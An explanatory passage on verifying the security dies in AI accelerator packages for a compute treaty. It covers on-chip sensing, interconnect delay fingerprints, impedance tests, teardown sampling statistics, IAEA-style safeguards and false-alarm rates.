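The sensing die switches chains of 10,000 inverters on and off at a chosen frequency, which makes the supply voltage ripple. Sensors on the same die measure the ripple by timing a signal through a row of delay elements, since a lower voltage slows the signal. The die takes another reading with the chains off and compares the two, which cancels slow drift. It repeats this at 20 or 50 frequencies, mostly between 100 and 900 megahertz, and compares the resulting profile with a stored one.

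The researchers used an AMD Virtex UltraScale+ FPGA with three programmable dies and a memory stack on a silicon interposer. They placed the sensors on one die and changed the circuits on the other two.

| Change | Location | Readings per set | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different circuits | Neighbouring die | 500 | Distinguishable profiles |
| 133 die-to-die wires in use instead of 129 | Interposer | 1,000 | Detected |
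| Same function, different routing | Farther die | 500 | Distinguishable profiles |
| Trojan added to an encryption circuit | Neighbouring die | 500 | Detected |

The main statistical test, Welch's *t*-test, divides the difference between two averages by its expected random error. Monfared and colleagues counted a score above 4.5 as a real difference, and two sets of readings from the same trojan-free circuit scored below it. With 500 readings in each set, a shift of 0.28 standard deviations is enough to reach 4.5, so the test is very sensitive to changes in one device. Two genuine packages might differ by much more than this shift, and the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates across a population of devices.

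All the changes came from reprogramming the FPGA. Nobody swapped a die, or cut, moved or added a wire, and the interposer test changed only how many existing wires were in use. The results are good evidence that a die can sense how a neighbouring die's circuits are configured, but weaker evidence that it would detect a physically altered interposer.

The tests also took place in a laboratory and didn't cover ageing. Regular recalibration and the on-off comparison help with temperature drift, but the researchers still want controlled tests across temperatures and with electrical interference. The signal was weaker from the farther die, which matters in a package with twelve logic dies. A full set of eight sensors and eight inverter arrays took up 15.7 percent of the sensing die's logic blocks, which is a large share for a small security die.

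Related studies use circuits on a chip to detect changes around it. *ImpedanceVerif* uses circuits inside an FPGA to detect tampering with the circuit board. In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) ran a similar sensor on a 16-nanometre chip at several temperatures and detected the steps needed to expose the back of the silicon. This method could help reveal an attempt to reach the security die's key, but it doesn't identify the compute die next to it.

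### Testing the wires between dies

Factories routinely test the connections in a package. One die puts a known value on a wire, and the other reports what it received. This finds broken and crossed wires, but a substitute die could pass as easily as the original.

In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb made the test harder to pass by measuring how long each wire takes to carry a signal. The receiving die signals its neighbour to send a known pattern through the interposer, then shifts its own clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) until it misses half of the rising signals. The total shift gives the delay. Small variations in the wire and in the transistors at each end make the delays different in every package.

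One study measured 288 wires on each of 20 multi-die FPGAs rented from Amazon. The average delay in one reading from a single chip was 673 picoseconds. To cancel clock errors, the study used the difference in delay between paired neighbouring wires. Summed over all 144 pairs, these values changed by an average of 68 picoseconds, and at most 124, between two readings of the same device. Readings from different devices differed by an average of 848 picoseconds and at least 686. The study estimates an error rate of about 2 in 10^24, but this assumes that the bell curves fitted to data from 20 devices remain accurate far outside the measured range.

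Warming the chip by about 25 °C slowed the wires by an average of 3.7 percent, and some slowed twice as much as others. Without a correction, hot and cold readings from one device could differ almost as much as readings from two different devices. Correcting for the average slowdown removed most of this difference. An ageing test found no effect, but it lasted only about three hours, half of them at 50 °C.

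This is the most direct published evidence that two particular dies are connected. If the compute die sends and the security die receives, a match suggests that both dies and the tested wires are the ones inspectors recorded. But the match covers only the tested wires, and the FPGA has 17,280 across each boundary. The compute die also has to send the test pattern, and it could send its ordinary traffic another way afterwards, so a delay test can't rule out a bypass.

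The reference measurement also has to be taken when the die can be trusted to be the audited one. MITRE's patent *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (granted June 2026) uses the first measurement as the reference for later ones. If someone swapped the die before then, the reference would come from the substitute.

*2.5D Root of Trust*, by Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, proposes building the security circuits into the interposer, which would remove the need for such a test. Every die would have to communicate through these circuits because it would have no other connection. The paper demonstrates this in simulation with 64 small processor cores. The scheme depends on trusted parties making the interposer and assembling the package, so the inspector would have to verify a much larger object. Deric and Holcomb point out that an active interposer big enough for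 every die is also hard to manufacture without defects.

### Who does the sensing

ChipletQuake and the delay test both rely on a die that the verifier already trusts. If the security die does the sensing, the verifier has to trust its circuits before believing its report, so the report can't be evidence that those circuits are the audited ones.

Self-sensing can still help once the inspector has other reasons to trust the die. If inspectors watched the assembly and recorded the die's surroundings that day, a later report matching that record would suggest that the die still has the same neighbours. It would not show that the report came from the package in front of the inspector.

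An external instrument avoids the circularity. Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Silicon Echoes*, sent high-frequency waves into a chip's power supply and measured the reflection. If *S* is the reflected wave as a fraction of the one sent in, the impedance is

*Z* = 50 × (1 + *S*) / (1 − *S*) ohms

Researchers detected trojans and rerouted circuits on 28-nanometre FPGAs without having to activate the trojans. Detecting smaller changes required higher frequencies, in the gigahertz range. To distinguish tampering from ordinary differences between chips, they used a method that lines up two curves of similar shape even when one is shifted in frequency.

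Those FPGAs had a single die each, and an accelerator would be much harder to measure. If it drew all its 1,400 watts at 0.8 volts, the current would be 1,750 amps, and an impedance of even a thousandth of an ohm would use up the entire voltage. The impedance at low frequencies must therefore be lower than that, and a thousandth of an ohm already reflects 99.996 percent of the wave. Higher frequencies reveal more about the silicon, but the security die covers only about half a percent of the interposer, and all the other dies contribute to the reflection. Mosavirik and colleagues also note that removing a heat sink changes the reading, so ordinary maintenance could look like tampering.

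Antennas can take measurements without touching the power supply. *New side-channel and techniques for hardware trojan detection* uses radio waves scattered back from the chip, and criticises earlier methods for ignoring manufacturing variation or assuming that a trusted sample exists. Mosavirik and colleagues object that this approach needs carefully chosen frequencies and good isolation from radio noise, which a data centre is unlikely to provide. But impedance checks need a trusted reference and can miss very small changes, as *SenTrojan* (2026) notes for sensor circuits.

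Designers could give the security die its own power pins, so that an external instrument could measure it without going through the compute die's supply. However, the security die would then lose much of its ability to sense the compute die through a shared power network.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would use two sealed packages of the same design, each containing a genuine, working security die. For each challenge, a hidden coin toss would decide which die answers, and the answer would always arrive over the same wire. The testers could use any instrument outside the packages and would have to name the package that answered. Testers who were only guessing would name the right package 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

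The next version of the experiment would choose which die answers from among those in a single package. A multi-die FPGA would work, because a laboratory can load the same answering circuit into any of its dies. Another coin toss could decide whether a processor's traffic passes through the security die or takes a different route, which would test the connection as well as the source of the answer.

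An opposing team should then control everything except the security dies and try to make the testers name the wrong die. The packages would need lids, coolers and active neighbouring dies, and the teams should repeat the trials at different temperatures and after months of use. If the testers did no better than chance, inspectors would have to keep relying on witnessed placement and unbroken custody. If the testers still named the right die nearly every time, a routine challenge could replace much of the later imaging.

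## How small a change and how few altered packages must be caught

How much an inspector can leave to a routine challenge also depends on the violation the inspector fears. An agreement is much easier to verify if the host must alter thousands of accelerators to break it than if one altered package is enough. People who favour random teardown usually assume that cheating takes thousands of packages, while its critics often assume it takes only one.

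### Thousands of altered packages, or one

In a footnote to their doubts about inspecting finished chips, Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection might considerably constrain a host that would have to modify a broad array of hardware. But they consider it infeasible to guard this way against a single modified piece that could defeat the whole system. Their example is a device that lets a third party inside a trust boundary, such as a pod (a group of accelerators that work together), where it could read large amounts of unencrypted data.

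Breaking a limit on training takes many altered packages. One accelerator in a fleet of 100,000 supplies 0.001 percent of the computing power, so the host gains almost nothing by bypassing the security die in just one. A data leak, however, may require only one altered package in the right place. The host could be the victim of such a leak, since the data is usually its own, so it also has reason to worry about every package.

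System designers can partly control which case applies. If each security die holds only its own key and reports only on its own accelerator, an altered die can falsify only that accelerator's reports. If one die holds a key for a whole pod, or combines the reports of 1,000 others, altering it could do far more damage. Inspectors would then have to examine each of those few dies.

The number of packages needed for a violation can also fall over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how enforcement weakens as a violation takes less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find, but think monitoring of known chips will remain effective because it covers each chip individually. That reasoning applies better to an electrical test on every package than to teardown. If better algorithms cut the number of accelerators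 needed from 1,000 to 100, an inspector who relies on sampling has to open about ten times as many packages.

### What one die shows about another

The inspector needs statistics because, as Harack and colleagues point out, there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. No two chips are exactly alike, and PUFs rely on the differences. The inspector wants to know whether an unopened die has the same circuits as one that a laboratory has taken apart. Comparing them directly would require detailed images of both dies, and making those images would destroy the one in use.

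Dies printed from the same masks as the audited die start out with the same circuits. But the factory could have used a second set of masks for a few wafers, or a laboratory could have modified individual dies afterwards.

### The sampling formula

Suppose there are *N* packages, the host has altered *K* of them, and the inspector opens *n* at random. The chance of opening at least one altered package is

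*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only good packages. For small samples, it is close to (1 − *K*/*N*)^*n*.

The table shows how many packages must be opened for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered package in a fleet of 100,000. The cost again assumes $40,000 per accelerator. Prices for large orders are rarely public, but the share of the fleet destroyed doesn't depend on them.

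| Altered packages | Packages to open | Share of the fleet | Hardware destroyed | To open if teardown misses 10% of alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% | $12 million | About 330 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3% | $118 million | About 3,280 |
| 10 | About 25,900 | 26% | $1.0 billion | About 28,800 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% | $3.8 billion | Impossible |

When the host has altered 1,000 packages (the first row), an inspector needs to open relatively few, and opening a tenth more makes up for an imperfect teardown. When it has altered only one (the last row), sampling is impractical, and an imperfect teardown would have only a 90 percent chance of catching it even if the inspector opened the entire fleet.

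If 1 percent of the packages are altered, the inspector would open about 300 whether the fleet has 10,000 or a million. But a host that wants a certain amount of hidden computing power needs a fixed number of altered accelerators, which is a smaller share of a larger fleet. If it needs 1,000 and owns a million, the inspector has to open nearly 3,000.

A fleet with 1,000 altered packages would produce a clean sample of 298 only one time in 20. That doesn't mean a clean sample gives a 95 percent chance that the fleet is clean. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a guide to quality control, notes that a clean random sample never rules out bad items in the rest of the lot. Commercial buyers can accept this because they agree with the supplier on how many defects to tolerate, but under a treaty, one confirmed alteration might be enough to accuse the host of cheating.

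### Where the sampling can go wrong

The formula assumes that every package has the same chance of selection. If inspectors always choose from the hall nearest the entrance, the host can put its altered packages somewhere else, and the chance of finding one is zero however many they open. The same is true if the host learns in advance which packages they will choose. The host also must not be able to swap a package after the draw. If it replaced half of the altered packages that inspectors selected, they would need a sample of about 600 to have the same 95 percent chance of finding one.

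Who draws the sample also matters. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* warns that a buyer can't settle the question by buying and testing extra chips, because the buyer may be colluding with the manufacturer and has to convince other parties. Under a treaty, the host's own teardowns would reassure only the host, not the inspector.

The formula works even if the altered packages are unevenly spread, provided that inspectors sample from the whole fleet. It can fail if they sample one batch and apply the result to another. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 packages came from a second packaging plant, and all 500 contain the wrong die. A random sample of 298 has a 22 percent chance of including none of them. If inspectors treat each plant's output as a separate stratum and open at least one package from each, they are certain to select an altered package.

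Stratifying requires many more samples if inspectors want the same confidence about every batch. With ten batches of 10,000, they would have to open 294 packages from each, or 2,940 in total, to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered package in any batch where 1 percent were altered. It makes more sense to concentrate on batches with a gap in their chain of custody and take smaller samples from the rest.

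Inspectors can also spread the work over time. If 1 percent of the fleet is altered and they open 100 packages a year, they have a 63 percent chance of finding an altered one in the first year and about 95 percent by the end of the third. That may be enough to deter a host that fears discovery, but a host that needs only six months to train a forbidden model might take the risk. Earlier samples also provide no evidence about packages the host alters later.

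### Shavit's calculation for AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies this kind of sampling to AI chips. Chips would keep occasional records of the model they are training, and inspectors would examine a random selection of chips, confirming each serial number, reading the records and looking for signs of tampering. The inspection wouldn't destroy the chip. Shavit expects most hardware attacks to leave physical damage that would be nearly impossible to hide, particularly with tamper-evident packaging.

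The number of chips to inspect in each period is roughly

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

where *p* is the desired chance of detection and *q* is the share of chips that contain evidence. Take a training run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, on a fleet of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Finishing it in 30 days would occupy about 990 chips. Each would record an average of three snapshots in that time, but because the timing is random, about 5 percent would record none. That makes *q* about 0.94 percent. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 245 chips a month, or about 2,980 a year.

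Shavit finds that a host that uses fewer chips for longer raises its chance of escaping detection by less than 5 percent, because each chip then has to go through more rounds of inspection. Collusion is a greater problem, since several companies could each contribute a small share of their chips to the same run. Shavit proposes treating all the companies' chips as one large fleet, which requires many more inspections.

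Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, now put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would roughly double the workload if nothing else changed.

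Inspecting this many chips is manageable only because inspection leaves them intact. Destroying 232,000 accelerators a year would cost more than $9 billion at $40,000 each. Shavit's inspectors also look for a record that the chip itself made, so they have to trust the circuits that made it. Tearing down a much smaller sample of chips could help establish that trust.

### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

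The IAEA has used sampling of this kind for decades. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) says the agency measures its performance by the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency starts from the smallest violation that matters and works back to the number of items an inspector must check. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to settle on an equivalent number of accelerators.

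The IAEA's formula, a common approximation of the exact one, is *n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*K*)), where β is the acceptable chance of missing every defect. For the fleet of 100,000 with 1,000 altered packages, it gives a sample of 300 instead of the exact 298. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* provides exact tables for American inventories of up to 15,000 items.

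Nuclear inspectors also have to consider how much material is missing from each item. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. Someone who wants 8 kilograms could empty four cans or take 5 percent from each of 80. To have a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one affected can, inspectors would have to check 527 cans if four were empty, but only 36 if 80 were short. Inspectors therefore check many items with a crude method, which is enough to spot an empty can, and a few with an instrument precise enough to detect a 5 percent shortfall. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers three types of measurement and a way to combine several methods in one plan.

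A host could bypass the security die completely in 1,000 of its accelerator packages, or divert 1 percent of the traffic in all 100,000. The small diversion might involve only a few wires and be very hard to see, but it would be in every package the inspector opened. The inspector therefore needs to examine a few packages very carefully to catch small, widespread changes, and to check many packages quickly to catch large changes in a few.

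The comparison has limits. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* states that simple safeguards formulas assume every item holds the same amount of nuclear material and a cheat takes the same amount from each. The paper also separates the chance of selecting an altered item from the chance of recognising that it has been altered. Nuclear inspectors can measure how well a scale or radiation detector performs, but nobody has comparable figures for recognising an altered security die in a sealed accelerator.

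Sampling also covers only declared items. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, but an earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. Even a perfect inspection of 100,000 declared accelerators would likewise miss any that the host hadn't declared.

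### A staged inspection of 100,000 packages

Inspectors could apply the same principle to accelerators by testing every package electrically and using slower methods on smaller random samples. Suppose they send a challenge to all 100,000 packages, take quick infrared or acoustic images of 5,000, X-ray 500 and tear down 50. They draw each sample separately from the whole fleet.

Each detection rate below is an illustrative assumption about how likely a method is to reveal the alteration in a package that inspectors have selected. A "twin" is an unrecorded die made from the same masks. The substitute is a die of another design that holds a key copied from a recorded die.

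| Alteration | Challenge (100,000) | Quick image (5,000) | X-ray (500) | Teardown (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without a recorded key | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitute with a copied key | 0 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Bypass in the interposer | 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Small change to the circuits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

If the methods fail independently, these rates give the following chances of detecting at least one altered package.

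| Alteration | 1,000 altered | 100 altered | 1 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without a recorded key | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Substitute with a copied key | Over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| Bypass in the interposer | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Small change to the circuits | 36% | 4% | 0.05% |

The plan destroys $2 million of hardware and works well against the larger alterations. Against 100 substitutes, the quick images provide most of the chance of detection, even though they miss half of the substitutes they cover. The plan is weak against small circuit changes, which only teardown can reveal. Inspectors would have to open about 330 packages instead of 50 to reliably find at least one of 1,000 such changes. If the host put the change in the masks instead, a single teardown would have a 90 percent chance of finding it.

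If only one package has been altered, only the twin is likely to be caught, because only the challenge covers every package. If a single altered package could defeat an agreement, the agreement therefore has to rely on checks that cover the whole fleet, such as keys, seals and witnessed assembly.

Harack and colleagues note that no arms agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable and that governments will have to decide how much certainty they need. They suggest adjusting the intensity of the checks to that level. In their plan, inspectors worried about bypasses could double the number of X-rays, which would raise the chance of detecting 100 bypasses from 26 percent to 42 percent.

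### When detection rates multiply

Two checks that each miss 10 percent of alterations will together miss only 1 percent if they fail independently. In general, the chance that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the individual miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined miss rate is 5.5 percent. If both checks always miss the same alterations, it is 10 percent, and the second check adds nothing.

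Quick acoustic images and X-rays may well fail together, because both depend on the die's outline and bumps, and a substitute that matches the audited die in both respects could pass either check. A signature and an image are less likely to fail together, because copying a key and matching a die's shape are different tasks. A well-funded host could still do both, and it would choose an alteration that defeats as many of the checks as possible. To get a reliable combined detection rate, inspectors would therefore have to let an opposing team try to defeat the whole set of checks and count how many altered packages pass, rather than test each method separately on ordinary defects.

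Repeating one method has the same problem. The figure of about 330 teardowns assumes that the laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each altered die it examines. If the laboratory always misses a certain kind of change, such as a swap between two gates that look the same, opening more packages won't reveal it.

### False alarms

A test with a low error rate can still produce many false alarms when inspectors use it on every package. If quick imaging wrongly flags 1 percent of good packages, a sweep of all 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose the fleet contains 100 substitutes and imaging detects half of them. Only 50 of about 1,050 flagged packages would be altered, or roughly one in 21. Opening every flagged package would destroy about $42 million of hardware.

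X-raying the flagged packages first is cheaper. If X-rays also wrongly flag 1 percent of good packages and detect 90 percent of substitutes, about 10 false alarms and 45 substitutes would remain. But false alarms can be correlated too. A slightly warped or repaired package might look odd in both images.

Inspectors could instead require a bigger difference from the reference before flagging a package, but they would miss more altered ones. Suppose measurements of good packages follow a bell curve and an altered package typically lies 2.33 standard deviations from the average. A threshold at that point flags 1 percent of good packages and half of the altered ones. Raising the threshold to 3.09 standard deviations flags only 0.1 percent of good packages, but only 22 percent of altered ones.

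The electrical test would also produce false alarms. Harack and colleagues caution that AI chips often need maintenance or fail completely, so losing contact with one isn't reliable evidence of tampering. If one good package in 10,000 failed to respond each week, inspectors would have about 10 cases to investigate every week and 520 a year. They would need to require the host to keep every dead package until they had examined it. Otherwise the host could discard an altered package and report it as an ordinary failure.

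A single alarm is therefore weak grounds for an accusation. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a sweep of 100,000 packages below 5 percent, the test's false alarm rate would have to be about one in two million. Confirming a rate that low would take nearly six million tests on good packages without a false alarm, far more than anyone is likely to run. The two sides would do better to agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm, starting with repeating the test and tearing down only packages that keep failing.
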